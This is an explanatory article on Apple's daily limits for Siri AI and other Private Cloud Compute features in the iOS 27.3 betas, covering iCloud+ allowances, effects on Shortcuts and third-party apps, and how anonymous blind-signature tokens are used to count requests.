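# Apple's daily limits on Siri AI and the higher allowances for iCloud+ subscribers

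## What did Apple change, and when?

Siri AI is the new, conversational version of Siri, the assistant on Apple's phones, tablets, computers and watches. On 16 November 2026, Apple began testing daily limits on Siri AI and other AI features that depend on its servers, in the second test version of iOS 27.3, an update to the iPhone's operating system. Each device has a free daily allowance. Subscribers to most plans of iCloud+, Apple's paid storage service, get more, ranging from up to 2 times to up to 20 times the free allowance, depending on the plan. Apple has not published the size of the free allowance, so customers cannot tell from its figures how much use a plan allows.

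### Siri AI, Apple's servers and iCloud+

Apple introduced Siri AI on 8 June 2026. Apple (2026) described an assistant that can draw on the user's personal information, use the web to answer questions on almost any subject, and take account of what is on the screen. Apple Intelligence is the company's name for the AI features of its devices, including Siri AI, the image-generating app Image Playground, and several photo-editing tools.

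According to iPhone in Canada's *Downloaded the iOS 27 Beta?* (2026), basic requests run on the phone, while more complex ones go to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system for AI requests that need larger models than a device can run. Apple designed it so that nobody can tie a request to the person who made it. The new limits apply to the features that use these servers, so a person who only asks Siri to set timers and send texts should never notice them.

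iCloud+ is a monthly subscription, sold in plans from 50 gigabytes to 12 terabytes. tbreak's *Siri AI May Tell Power Users* called it an easy purchase to understand, because the customer paid for a stated amount of storage and got some cloud and privacy features with it. An allowance of AI requests is a vaguer product. Apple was already heading that way in June, as the title of MacRumors' *iCloud+ Is Starting to Look Like Apple's Paid AI Tier* (2026) suggests.

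Most of what follows concerns betas. A developer beta is an unfinished version of an operating system that Apple gives registered developers so they can test it and their apps before its general release. Developers opt in through the phone's settings. Public betas, for volunteers who aren't developers, usually follow soon afterwards. Levytam (2026) noted in *Apple Releases Third Public Betas of iOS 27.3, macOS 27.3, and More* that the public versions of 1 December were the same as those developers had received the day before. Apple can still change anything in a beta, including a usage limit.

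### From the June announcement to the release of iOS 27

Apple first mentioned the limits in June at WWDC, its annual developer conference. According to MacRumors' *iCloud+ Subscribers Get Higher Apple Intelligence Usage Limits in iOS 27*, Apple said that some Apple Intelligence features had daily limits because they relied on "powerful server models", and that most iCloud+ plans would bring more access. The statement did not mention Siri AI, but it introduced its one example, image generation, with the word "including", so Siri AI could still have been among the limited features. MacRumors guessed from the word "most" that the cheapest plan would bring no increase, and Apple's November table confirmed this.

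At the end of July Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, returned to the subject on the company's quarterly earnings call, saying he expected "some kind of upgrade possibilities" on iCloud+ for people who wanted more AI. KNTS, in *Apple may make heavy AI users pay through iCloud+*, stressed that Cook had called it early and said Apple had not fully decided how to balance the cost of computing against what users pay. Mark Gurman, who covers Apple for Bloomberg, thought there was little news in Cook's remarks. MacRumors' *2TB iCloud+ Plan to Feature Another Key Benefit With iOS 27* quoted him as saying that the plan dated from WWDC, and that 2-terabyte subscribers would have higher limits for Siri AI as well as for Apple Intelligence. Apple did not link the limits to Siri AI by name until some weeks later.

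Apple disclosed the daily limits on Siri AI on 9 September. iClarified's *Apple Confirms Siri AI Will Have Daily Usage Limits* (2026) traced the disclosure to a footnote in an announcement about health features for new Apple Watches. In an accompanying new support document, Apple listed Siri AI among the features it would limit and said customers could pay for more access. MacRumors' *Apple's Fine Print* pointed out that Apple did not say how much it would charge or how it would collect the fee.

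On 14 September, Apple released iOS 27 and the corresponding operating systems for its other devices. They included Siri AI, which was still labelled a beta and at first worked only in English. Apple added more languages on 26 October.

### The iOS 27.3 betas

Apple released the first beta of iOS 27.3 to developers on 3 November, a week after the public release of iOS 27.2, according to MacRumors' *Apple Seeds First iOS 27.3 Beta* (2026). It introduced the limits in the second beta, on 16 November, and on the same day rewrote its support document and added a table of iCloud+ plans. The table gives each plan's allowance as a multiple of a "Standard Device Limit", Apple's name for the free daily allowance of one device. Hackett (2026) reproduced the table in *Limits Coming to Apple Intelligence and Siri AI for Those Without iCloud+*, wrote "Who knows!" about what the limits actually are, and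 compared the table to a "Bezos chart", a joke about charts without numbers.

On 25 November, a developer who posts as pdfu gave a partial answer, inferring from the second beta's code that Siri AI has a free allowance of 20 "tokens" a day on each device. Each token authorises one call to Private Cloud Compute, and a single question can use more than one. IT之家's *iOS 27.3前瞻苹果AI限额* (2026), a detailed Chinese summary of the post, gives the date as 26 November, which it already was in China.

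In early December, two Apple news sites compared this figure with an earlier, much larger one. Chawake (2026), in *Siri AI daily limits could plunge by up to 94%*, reported a fall from 320 requests per device to 20 for free users. AppleInsider's *Siri AI limits are severely cut for iPhone users without iCloud+* (2026) reported a 93% drop for some users and said paying subscribers would lose requests too. The 94% and 93% figures probably describe the same cut, since going from 320 to 20 is a 93.75% reduction.

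Neither the 20 nor the 320 is an official figure. In September, Apple was still describing limits as something for the future, and it gave no number. The two figures may also be in different units, since Chawake counts requests and pdfu counts calls to the server. The percentage is meaningful only if the 320 also refers to calls.

### How far to trust pdfu

MacRumors, which often reports pdfu's discoveries, has called the poster a "code explorer" and a "proven leaker". Some evidence supports the second label. A September article on MacRumors' *pdfu* page reported that Apple had tested surround sound from four HomePod speakers connected to an Apple TV, and in October Apple announced a new Apple TV with that feature. Other findings concern products already on sale, so any owner can check them. One is a restriction on which apps can fill the third of the small status displays at the top of an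 iPhone 18 Pro.

This decent record is a good reason to believe that the number 20 is in the code of the second beta, but a weaker reason to believe that iPhone owners will get 20. A HomePod feature takes months of engineering, so traces of it in the code are a strong sign that Apple means to ship it. A daily quota is one number, and Apple could presumably change it without sending out a new version of iOS, because Apple's servers check each device's remaining allowance and issue the tokens, according to IT之家's summary. Apple has also distributed two later versions since the second beta.

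Levytam's *How Siri AI's Daily Limits Work in iOS 27.3* (2026), Gizchina's *Siri AI's 20-Token Daily Limit, Is it too small?* (2026) and IT之家 all took the figure from pdfu, so they count as only one piece of evidence. Gizchina said that Apple had confirmed none of the numbers and that they could still change.

Van Genabith (2026), in *Apple verteilt iOS 27.3 und Co. als Release Candidate*, wrote that some beta testers had reached their daily limit after a few fairly simple requests. These reports suggest that the limit is already active in the betas and that some people will find it tight, but they don't show whether it is 20, 15, or a number that changes with demand.

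Apple has confirmed that the limits are daily and apply separately to each device and each category of feature. It has also confirmed that simple Siri commands still work after the limit is reached, and that most iCloud+ plans raise the allowance by a stated multiple. Apple has described the size of the allowance only as "generous".

### What Apple rewrote in its support document

Apple changed the support document enough between September and November that an article based on the September version can mislead a reader of the November one. *Apple Details Siri AI Daily Usage Limits for 2027*, by Hackett and Viticci, quotes the November wording used here.

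| | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Limits will come "in the future" | Limits in the present tense, with increased access from the 27.3 release |
| Period | Not stated | Daily |
| At the limit | The feature becomes available again after "a time out period" | Siri AI pauses advanced requests until the limit resets or the user upgrades; everyday requests still work |
| Getting more | "For a fee" | With an eligible iCloud+ plan |
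| Free allowance | Not stated | A "generous" limit for Siri AI, with no number |
| Differences between plans | Only the number of home cameras with AI features | Up to 2 to 20 times the Standard Device Limit on eligible plans |

The change that matters most to customers is how they pay for extra usage. In September, Apple wrote only that increased access would be available for a fee, which could reasonably have meant a new charge, such as a separate AI subscription of the kind other companies sell. In November, the fee turned out to be the price of iCloud+. MacRumors' *Apple Says iCloud+ Plans Will Not Include Increased Siri AI Usage* (2026) reported that people who already had an eligible plan would get the extra allowance at no additional cost in most countries, with the United Kingdom as the exception. Everyone else still has to pay, so the word "fees" in the headline of AppleInsider's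 *Siri AI daily usage limits and fees will launch with iOS 27.3* (2026) is a fair description for people without a subscription.

The November text also describes a less strict limit. Under the September wording, a person who used up a feature's allowance would temporarily lose that feature, and Siri AI was one of the features listed. Apple now says that everyday requests will continue to work at the limit, while advanced requests will stop. Its example of an everyday request is texting a friend the address of a party. The advanced version also asks Siri to work out when the two of them must leave home to arrive on time.

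One sentence in the new version is ambiguous. Apple wrote that some features "have limits where increased access is available with eligible iCloud+ plans", and added that this starts with the 27.3 release. MacRumors and AppleInsider both took this to mean that the limits themselves start with 27.3. But the sentence can also mean that only the paid increase starts then, and that a looser limit was already in place. The reported earlier allowance of 320 fits this second reading fairly well. If that reading is right, iOS 27.3 tightens a limit that few people had reached, rather than introducing one.

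Apple kept one passage almost word for word. In both versions, the limits may vary with the feature, the complexity of the request, demand on the system, Apple's policies and "other factors", so Apple could have changed the limits even if it had published numbers.

### "2027 software releases" does not mean next year

Both versions of the document also contain the phrase "2027 software releases", which is easy to misread. Viticci's headline and first sentence both place the limits in 2027, so a reader could conclude that nothing will happen before January.

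The phrase "2027 software releases" appears to be Apple's name for the systems numbered 27, such as iOS 27, iPadOS 27 and macOS 27, rather than for software released in 2027. Apple numbers its systems for the year after their autumn release, so iOS 26 came out in September 2025 and iOS 27 in September 2026. Apple wrote in the same document that Siri AI is available for free "starting with" these releases, and people have been using it since 14 September 2026. Apple also tied the increased access to the 27.3 release, which AppleInsider expected in December 2026 (*iOS 27.3 public beta 3 is available*, 2026). Apple does not define the phrase in the passages that Hackett and Viticci quoted, so this reading is an inference, though a strong one.

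### Has Apple released iOS 27.3?

As of 7 December 2026, Apple had not released iOS 27.3 or iPadOS 27.3 to the public. It gave developers the release candidate that day, a week after the third beta. MacRumors' *Apple Seeds iOS 27.3 and iPadOS 27.3 Release Candidates* (2026) explained that a release candidate becomes the public version if testers find no further faults in it. Van Genabith expected the final version the following week. Until it arrives, the 27.3 limits affect only people who have installed a test version, and Apple can still change them.

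## Which requests count against the limit?

A request appears to count when the device has to send it to one of Apple's server models. Apple has never stated the rule this simply. It lists four categories of limited features and, for Siri AI, also gives examples of requests that stop working once the limit is reached and requests that still work.

### The four categories

Apple's list, which Viticci quoted, begins with Siri AI. This is the only category in which Apple distinguishes between simple and advanced requests.

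The second category, images, covers Image Playground and the AI editing tools in the Photos app. Clean Up removes unwanted objects from a photo, Extend generates more of the scene beyond the photo's edges, and Spatial Reframing changes the apparent camera angle. Apple mentions no exemption for simple edits, so removing one bird from the sky presumably counts if a server does the work. MacRumors expected heavy users of Image Playground to notice the difference in limits between plans.

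Requests to two AI models in Shortcuts, AFM Cloud and AFM Cloud Pro, count against the limit. Apple lists them under "Workflows and automation". Shortcuts is an app that lets people combine actions into automated routines, and one of those actions can send text to an AI model and pass the answer to the next action. Both AFM (Apple Foundation Model) models run on Apple's servers, and only some paid plans include the Pro version.

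Finally, requests from third-party apps count if they use Apple's models on Private Cloud Compute, such as when a travel app plans an itinerary with Apple's server model. They shouldn't count if the app uses another company's model or the smaller Apple model on the phone.

The list is open-ended. Apple wrote that the limited features "aren't limited to" these categories, and in another sentence, which Hackett quoted, that it limits "these feature categories and other features". Features that aren't listed, such as Writing Tools, which rewrites and summarises text, may therefore still be limited. Apple also restricts some features by something other than the number of requests. In September it wrote that the Home app would provide AI video summaries for only a certain number of cameras, depending on the plan.

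### Everyday and advanced requests

Apple's "advanced" requests are the ones that Velasco (2026), in *Your iPhone Gets a Daily Siri AI Cap*, called "complex".

Apple has said only that everyday requests still work after a person reaches the limit, so they could in principle count toward it before then. Hackett took Apple to mean that these requests are outside the limits, and Gizchina reports that pdfu also says basic commands don't count.

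Apple gives two examples each of everyday and advanced requests. The everyday ones are setting a timer for three minutes and "Text Mark that Annika's party is at 123 Main Street." The advanced ones are adding a summary of a note about a trip to San Francisco to an email draft, and a version of the party message that includes a departure time but in which the user doesn't state the address.

Both requests about the party end with Mark getting a text that includes an address. In the everyday version, the user supplies the address, and Siri only has to find Mark in the contacts and put the user's words into a message. In the advanced version, Siri has to find the address, perhaps in an invitation or a calendar entry, and the party's start time. It then has to estimate the travel time from home, work out a departure time and write a message that contains all of this.

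So the advanced request leaves out information that Siri must look up, takes several steps that depend on each other, and requires Siri to compose something. The San Francisco request has all these features too, so the examples don't show whether any one of them would be enough. Apple doesn't say whether "Text Mark the address for Annika's party" would count without the question about departure time. Siri would have to look up the address, but it would have nothing to calculate and almost nothing to write.

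The lookup itself may not need a server. Apple (2026) said in June that Siri AI uses the Spotlight index, a catalogue of what the device stores, and that this index works entirely on the device. Siri AI more likely needs the server to decide what to look up, in what order, and what to do with the results. This fits Gizchina's explanation of pdfu's findings, in which planning a task, using a tool and answering can each require a separate call to Apple's servers.

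If this is right, whether a request is everyday or advanced depends on what the on-device model can do, and the same request may be classed differently on different devices. Apple said Siri AI offers more on products that support its most capable on-device model, so a newer iPhone might handle a request itself that an older one sends to the server. Apple hasn't said whether this happens, or whether the newer phone's owner would use less of the allowance as a result.

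For now, a reasonable rule of thumb is that a request is everyday if it asks for one simple action and includes everything Siri needs to do it.

### Some harder cases

The rule of thumb is least helpful for questions, because all four of Apple's examples are instructions to do something.

The general-knowledge question "How tall is Mont Blanc?" is short and needs no personal data, and Siri could answer questions like it long before Siri AI. "Why did the Roman Republic fall?" is just as short, but a good answer requires a model to write a few paragraphs, possibly after searching the web. Apple's wording doesn't establish whether either question is everyday or advanced, though it would be natural to class the first as everyday and the second as advanced.

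Gizchina reported an example from pdfu, not Apple, in which a person asks Siri to find a bookshop that is open now. According to pdfu, this request counts against the limit and takes two calls to the server. One call might work out that Siri needs to search for nearby shops and their opening hours, and the other might turn the results into an answer. A request can evidently be advanced even if it is one short sentence with a one-line answer.

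Apple doesn't say whether it counts a conversation once or counts every message in it. This is a bigger gap, since Apple sells Siri AI as an assistant people can have a conversation with. If pdfu is right that Apple counts calls to the server, every follow-up that needs the server uses more of the allowance, and one carefully worded question uses less of it than a vague one followed by three corrections. It is also unclear whether a user's reply counts when Siri asks a question, such as which of two Marks to text.

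Summarising a note is close to Apple's San Francisco example, so it is probably an advanced request even when the user doesn't want the summary in an email. But the length of the note could matter. Apple recommends that app developers use its server model for long documents, because the on-device model can process much less text at once. If Siri works similarly, the phone might be able to summarise a shopping list by itself but not the minutes of a long meeting.

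Gizchina cited Mahmoud Itani of Macworld, who hit the limit after a handful of fairly light tasks despite having a plan with a higher allowance. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that a task that seems light to the user can still use a good deal of the allowance.

### What happens at the limit

Siri notifies users who reach the limit, and advanced requests then pause until the limit resets or the user upgrades. According to Khan (2026), in *Apple Intelligence is no longer unlimited*, the limit resets around midnight in the user's time zone, and unused requests don't carry over. Velasco expected that during the pause Siri would behave more like the old Siri, which could handle only simpler requests.

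A person who has reached the limit can still get many things done by doing the harder part themselves. For example, they can look up the address of Annika's party and then dictate it to Siri in a message to Mark. Apple uses that message as its example of an everyday request.

Apple hasn't explained what happens if the allowance runs out during a task. If a request needs three calls to the server and the allowance covers only two, Siri might refuse at the start, stop halfway or finish anyway. Stopping halfway would be the most annoying, particularly if Siri had already sent a message or changed a draft.

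The categories have separate limits, so a person who has used up the day's allowance for images can still make advanced Siri requests. It is less clear whether features within a category share a limit. Hackett wrote that each device has its own limit for each feature, whereas Khan wrote that it has one for each category. The difference matters most for images, because under a shared limit, removing strangers from photos would leave less for Image Playground. Gizchina listed Image Playground and the photo edits together when it reported pdfu's figures, which suggests a shared limit but doesn't prove it.

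The separate budgets may also vary by region. According to pdfu, they are active only in some countries, and devices elsewhere draw on a general pool. Heavy use of one feature there could leave less for the others.

Some requests belong to two categories. For example, a user might ask Siri to make a picture, or to run a shortcut that sends text to AFM Cloud. Apple hasn't said whether such a request counts against the allowance for Siri, the other feature, or both.

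### What changes for people who use Shortcuts

In *Does Apple Intelligence & Private Cloud Compute have usage amount limits?* (2026), a January thread on Apple's support forum, a Mac owner described using Shortcuts to summarise long texts on Private Cloud Compute. They ran the shortcut, which they had made themselves, more times a day than they could count and had never hit a limit. The top-ranked reply said that Apple's own models generally had no limits. People who use Apple's server models this heavily are now among the most likely to notice the new daily limits.

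Shortcuts can also use up an allowance quickly because it can repeat an action many times. A shortcut that summarises every document in a folder of 20 will make at least 20 requests, even if the owner starts it only once. Some shortcuts run automatically, at a set time or when a message arrives, so the owner may not realise how often they call the server.

Apple's list includes only the cloud models, so the limit should not affect a shortcut that uses the on-device model. Users can give simple steps, such as finding the date in an email, to the on-device model and keep the cloud models for long or difficult texts.

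### What changes for other companies' apps

Apple's Foundation Models programming framework lets developers use Apple's models in their own apps, with a choice between a model on the device and a larger one on Private Cloud Compute. The comparison below comes from Apple's developer guide *Adding server-side intelligence with Private Cloud Compute*. The word counts are approximate, converted from Apple's figures of 4K and 32K, which count fragments of text somewhat shorter than a word.

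| | On-device model | Server model |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | None | Yes |
| Works without a connection | Yes | No |
| Text it can handle at once | About 3,000 words | About 24,000 words |
| Extended reasoning before answering | No | Yes, at three levels |

When an app uses the server model, the request counts against the user's allowance, and the developer pays nothing. Apple (2026) explained this at its June conference in the talk *Build with the new Apple Foundation Model on Private Cloud Compute*. This is generous to small developers, because a popular feature can't produce a large bill. But a developer can't guarantee that the feature will work, because a customer who has paid for the app may still run out of requests by the afternoon and have to pay Apple for iCloud+ to get more.

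In the talk, Apple described a limit per user, with requests counted using the user's iCloud account. The support document describes a limit per device. Both can be true if the account's subscription determines the size of the allowance and each device gets its own, but Apple hasn't said this explicitly. Apps don't get their own allowances under either description, so they seem to compete for the same requests. A recipe app might therefore fail at dinner time because a travel app used up the allowance that morning.

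An app can check whether its user is below the daily limit, close to it or past it. If the user has no requests left, the next request fails with an error that identifies the cause. The app can then look up when the allowance resets, although Apple warns that this date is sometimes missing. The guide describes no way to find out how many requests remain, so a developer who follows it can warn users that they are running low but can't show them a countdown.

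Apple also advises developers to tell users about the limit with a lasting on-screen message beside a button that shows the upgrade options. It discourages pop-up alerts because users would dismiss and forget them. In the talk, Apple demonstrated this with an app that summarises articles, and suggested disabling the button that makes the request. Developers can simulate both a nearly exhausted and an exhausted allowance while testing an app.

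A developer could instead switch to the on-device model when the user reaches the limit. Apple recommends this when the connection fails, and it takes little extra code. The on-device model would work well for a short text, but a long article might not fit. Switching may not work on an Apple Watch at all, since Apple said Private Cloud Compute made it possible to bring the framework to the watch.

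Large developers can't use the server model. According to Apple's *Accessing Private Cloud Compute*, a developer must belong to the App Store Small Business Program and have fewer than two million first-time downloads. A developer who stops meeting these conditions has six months to move to another solution. Gruber (2026), who writes the Apple blog Daring Fireball, pointed out that the download limit applies to any app the developer has ever released, including apps that don't use the server model, and objected that developers who exceed it can't pay for continued access. An app could therefore lose its AI features because it, or an older app by the same developer, exceeded the download limit.

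iCloud+ subscribers appear to get a higher allowance in third-party apps, although Gruber said they don't. Apple told developers in June that subscribers would have a higher limit, and wrote in its developer guide that people can upgrade iCloud+ for more access.

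## How does Apple count requests without knowing who made them?

A daily allowance requires a running total for each device, and a higher allowance for iCloud+ subscribers also requires some link to the subscriber's account. Most AI services get both by having users sign in and counting each request against their account. Apple can't do this on Private Cloud Compute, because it designed the system so that the servers handling a request can't link it to the person who made it.

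Apple counts the request tokens it issues, not the requests themselves. One server keeps the total and gives the device a limited number of tokens. The device attaches a token to each call to Private Cloud Compute, where another server checks that the token is genuine but can't tell who received it. AI Engineer, summarising a 2025 conference talk, compared this kind of token to an anonymous arcade coin. An arcade cashier could limit each customer to 20 coins a day, and the machines would still accept a coin from anybody.

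### From authentication to refusal

Apple publishes a security guide to Private Cloud Compute. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, compared Apple's documentation with the software on real devices. The details about the new limits come from pdfu, whose post La Rocco, in *KI-Kontingente im Detail*, describes at length. Together, these sources give the following sequence:

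1. The device proves to Apple's Identity Service that it may use Private Cloud Compute. In return it gets a long-lived credential, which Apple calls a Token Granting Token.
2. When a feature needs a server model, the device asks the Token Granting Service for request tokens. The service checks how much of the allowance remains.
3. If enough remains, the service issues a batch of tokens, usually five for a feature with a limit, and the device stores them.
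4. The device encrypts the user's request and sends it with one token attached. A gateway checks the token but can't read the request.
5. A server behind the gateway, called a node, decrypts the request, answers it and deletes it.
6. When the device has no tokens left, it asks for another batch. If the day's allowance has run out, the Token Granting Service refuses, and the device has nothing to attach to its next request.

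Dittmar and colleagues use Apple's documentation to describe almost all of this, including the batches and a cap on how many tokens a device can get. The daily allowance for each feature and the batch size of five come only from pdfu.

The cap is older than iOS 27.3. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Too Private to Tell*, used up the allowance of a Mac running macOS 26.0 and found that the Mac couldn't get new tokens until roughly the next day. Dittmar and colleagues made about 1,000 requests with one long-lived credential before Apple cut it off for the day. Few people would have noticed a cap that high, and it seems to have been meant to prevent abuse. Apple appears to have lowered and subdivided this existing limit in iOS 27.3, so it didn't need to invent a way of counting requests.

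Apple now issues tokens in smaller batches, though. Zhou and colleagues found that a device's target supply was about 50 tokens. If pdfu's figures are right, that is more than a free user's daily allowance for Siri AI, so Apple could hardly have kept issuing that many at a time.

Apple counts a token when it issues it, not when the device spends it. A phone that has just fetched its last batch of the day has no allowance left on Apple's server, even though it can still make five requests. Leftover tokens also make the daily total inexact. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, request tokens expired after about 12 hours. If that still holds, tokens fetched at 9 p.m. could work the next morning, after the midnight reset, while tokens fetched at breakfast could expire before the owner needs them. It isn't clear whether Apple credits expired tokens back to the allowance.

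The refusal can also come without warning. In *What signal should drive fallback for PrivateCloudComputeLanguageModel?*, a post on Apple's developer forum, a developer testing an app on a beta of macOS 27 reported that one request succeeded and the next failed about half a second later with a "rateLimited" error. No public signal had indicated that the app was near a limit. This happened before Apple introduced the limits in iOS 27.3, and Apple now promises to notify users who reach them.

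### Which server can identify the user?

According to pdfu, as reported by IT之家, the Token Granting Service can identify the user and look up the remaining allowance, but it never receives the question. In this account, the question goes to Private Cloud Compute, which can't connect it with a person.

According to Apple's documentation, as Dittmar and colleagues summarise it, the user becomes anonymous one step earlier, because even the Token Granting Service can't identify them. The Identity Service can identify the user, but it takes no part in handling requests. The Token Granting Service receives only the long-lived credential, which proves that the device is eligible without revealing whose it is.

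| Part of the system | Can it identify the user? | Can it read the question? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity Service | Yes | No |
| Token Granting Service | No, according to Apple's documentation; yes, according to pdfu | No |
| Relay run by another company | It has the network address | No |
| Gateway to Private Cloud Compute | No | No |
| Private Cloud Compute node | Not unless the question gives it away | Yes |

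pdfu may simply have treated the Identity Service and the Token Granting Service as one thing. But the new limits also give Apple a reason to change the design. HardverFokusz.hu's *Napi korlátot kap az Apple Intelligence és a Siri* (2026) reported that devices on the same account share the extra allowance from iCloud+. To enforce a shared total, the Token Granting Service has to add up the tokens it gives to a person's phone, tablet and computer, but a separate anonymous credential for each device doesn't show which devices belong together. Apple could identify each account by a random number instead of a name, but the service could still follow one customer's use across several devices.

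The free allowance could work without any of this, because Apple could count the tokens it issues for each long-lived credential. It could also recognise subscribers anonymously by having the Identity Service sign their credentials with a different key for each plan. However, a device could easily get around the limit if it can obtain a new credential and start again from zero. Dittmar and colleagues obtained six credentials for one device and account before Apple refused to issue more.

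For these reasons, pdfu's version is plausible for iOS 27.3, although it contradicts the older documentation. The two accounts differ on whether Apple can see how much a particular customer uses its servers. In both, the Token Granting Service has no access to the questions.

### What the relay hides

Anonymous tokens would do little to hide who made a request if the device connected directly to Apple's servers. Every internet connection has an IP address, and Apple could match the address on a request with the one a customer used to sign in to iCloud a minute earlier.

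Apple therefore sends the traffic through a relay run by other companies, including Cloudflare and Fastly, according to Zhou and colleagues. Under this method, called Oblivious HTTP, the relay can see the device's address but can't read the encrypted request. Apple can decrypt the request but sees only the relay's address. The protection depends on Apple and the relay operator not pooling their records, which would let them match requests with addresses.

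According to Apple's documentation, devices reach both the Token Granting Service and the gateway through the relay. They connect to the Identity Service without it, because that service has to identify the device.

*Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's 2024 post introducing the system, gives another reason for the relay. An attacker who had taken over one node might want to steer a particular person's requests to it. To do this by network address, the attacker would have to break into both the relay and Apple's load balancer, which assigns requests to nodes.

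### Blind signatures

Each token contains a long random number, and the gateway can reject any number it has already seen. This prevents anyone from copying a token and using it repeatedly. But if the Token Granting Service kept a list of which numbers it had given to which device, Apple could look up any token that arrived at the gateway and find out which device sent the request.

A blind signature prevents this by letting a server sign a number without seeing it. The cryptographer David Chaum proposed the idea in 1982, in *Blind Signatures for Untraceable Payments*, for electronic money that a bank could verify but not trace. He compared it to signing the outside of a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, which copies the signature onto the slip inside.

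Apple uses a version based on RSA, a common system for digital signatures. The server publishes two numbers, n and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. It signs a number m by calculating m^d mod n, where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Raising the signature to the power e, again mod n, gives m back, so anyone can check a signature but only the server can make one. To get a signature on m without revealing it, the device uses a second random number, r, as the envelope:

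1. The device sends m·r^e mod n.
2. The server raises this to the power d and returns the result, which equals m^d·r mod n because d cancels e.
3. The device divides by r and is left with m^d mod n, the server's signature on m.

For example, if n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, the device might choose m = 4 and r = 5. It calculates 4·5^3 = 500, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 5. The server calculates 5^7 = 78,125, divides by 33 and returns the remainder, 14.

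The device now divides 14 by 5. With remainders, this means multiplying by 20, because 5·20 = 100 leaves a remainder of 1. Since 14·20 = 280 leaves 16, the finished token consists of the number 4 and the signature 16. The gateway checks the token by calculating 16^3 = 4,096, which leaves 4, matching the token's number.

The server that issued the token saw only 5 and 14, and the gateway sees only 4 and 16. Apple can't match the two pairs even if it keeps both and knows d. The 5 could just as well have come from m = 7 and r = 17, since 7·17^3 also leaves a remainder of 5. Every m that shares no factor with 33 has an r that produces 5. More computing power wouldn't help, because the 5 contains no information about which m the device chose.

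Real tokens need two further protections against forgery. First, real systems use an n with more than 600 digits, because anyone can factor 33 into 3 and 11 and then work out d. Second, systems need to block a forgery that works even without d. A forger could choose the signature 2, calculate 2^3 = 8, and present 8 and 2 as a valid token that no server signed. To prevent this, RFC 9474, the published specification for RSA blind signatures, requires systems to scramble the number in a fixed way before signing, so that a forger can't find a number to fit a signature chosen in advance. Zhou and colleagues identify RFC 9474 as the basis of Apple's long-lived credentials, and Dittmar and colleagues report that Apple also signs the request tokens blindly.

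Apple had already presented similar tokens at its 2022 developer conference. Those tokens spare people CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to check that a visitor is human.

### Where the separation is weaker

The mathematics removes one link between a person and a request, but others remain. The most obvious is the content of the request. If someone asks Siri AI to write a letter and sign it with their full name, the node receives that name, and no token can prevent this. In this case, Apple protects the person by having the node delete the request after answering it.

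Dittmar and colleagues also found a way to group requests by device. The device sends its long-lived credential to the node inside the encrypted request, along with the request token. Apple's design adds a random value, called a salt, that shows whether a given request token came from a given credential. A node with all three could link several requests to the same device, but not determine whose device it was. If one of those requests contained the user's name, the node could connect that name to the others too.

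Apple reduces this risk by giving the three items only to the node that handles the request. It also publishes the nodes' software so outside researchers can check what it does. To build a profile, someone would therefore have to compromise nodes or get them to run different software without anyone noticing, and a single node handles only a small share of the traffic.

Timing is a subtler clue to who made a request. If a device fetched one token immediately before each request, Apple could guess that a token issued at 9:14:02 was the one that reached the gateway a second later. Storing tokens makes this much harder, because the device may have fetched a token hours before using it. Batches of five help less than a stock of 50, because the device has to fetch tokens more often and at least one request in five may closely follow a fetch. With millions of people using the system at once, timing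 is probably still a weak clue, but smaller batches make it a little stronger.

The count may not be exact, because Dittmar and colleagues managed to use the same "one-time" token between two and five times before it stopped working. They also found that tokens still worked after being moved from one Mac to another. So when pdfu writes that a device can't share its stored tokens with the owner's other devices, this probably describes where iOS keeps them rather than a cryptographic restriction. Zhou and colleagues used up one Mac's allowance by using its tokens on another Mac. Apple responded by making the stored tokens harder for other software to read.

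These experiments predate iOS 27.3. In June 2026, Dittmar and colleagues said that Apple had clarified its documentation in response to their findings but had not changed the protocol or its checks. A token that works more than once mattered little under a cap of about 1,000 requests, but Apple has a stronger reason to fix the problem now that it charges for a higher allowance.

### Why one question can cost two tokens

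A request token allows one call to Private Cloud Compute, whatever the length of the text. La Rocco contrasts this with other AI services, where a token is a small piece of text and a longer question uses more of them. On Apple's system, summarising a paragraph and summarising a long report should use one request token each if each takes one call.

The number of calls depends on how Siri carries out the task. The search for an open bookshop uses two tokens, according to pdfu, presumably because Siri needs one of Apple's AI models to plan the search and one to write the answer, but none to look up the shops. A simple image takes one call and one token, and IT之家 reports that complex tasks use two or three tokens.

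Apple counts calls rather than questions, so users can't predict how much of their allowance a question will use. Using one token per question would be easier for them, but the servers would then have to link calls that belonged to the same question, and Apple has tried to keep such links to a minimum. Because each call comes with its own token, the gateway doesn't need to connect it with any other.

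Apple may be making this relationship more complicated. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents, recorded two additions to the contents page of Apple's security guide: a "PCC Agent" that coordinates the use of tools across several nodes, and a "Multi-Turn Agent" that handles conversations over a connection that stays open. An agent on Apple's side could carry out several steps after a single call from the device, so a task with many steps needn't use many tokens. If Apple requires a token for each connection and not for each message, a few follow-up questions might also share one token. The descriptions on the contents page are too brief to confirm either possibility.

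According to IT之家, pdfu also found signs of a "refund" that would make simple requests use less of the daily allowance, but Apple hasn't activated it. A refund is hard to design because only the node can measure how much work a request took, and the node isn't supposed to be able to identify whose allowance to credit. To solve this, the node could give the device a voucher with a blind signature, which the device could later return to the Token Granting Service. The voucher would show the service that the customer had made a simple request, but not which one.

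### What separate budgets could reveal

Each category of feature has its own limit, so when a phone requests five tokens, it must specify whether they are for Siri AI, images or something else. The Token Granting Service uses this information to reduce the correct total.

The tokens need a label that the gateway can check. If they were all identical, Apple would have to rely on its own software to spend image tokens only on images, and someone who had modified their device could ask for image tokens and spend them on Siri.

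With blind signatures, if the device wrote a label such as "image" inside the sealed envelope, the server couldn't check it before signing. An obvious solution is to use a different signing key for each category. Suppose Siri tokens use n = 33, as in the example above, and image tokens use n = 55. The token with the number 4 and the signature 16 passes the Siri check but fails the image check, because 16^3 leaves a remainder of 26 when divided by 55, not 4.

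Apple's tokens already have a field that identifies the signing key, according to Zhou and colleagues, so Apple could add such a label without changing the format. Neither their study nor the one by Dittmar and colleagues describes labels for features, but both examined versions from before the new limits. The category labels and the separate keys are therefore both inferences.

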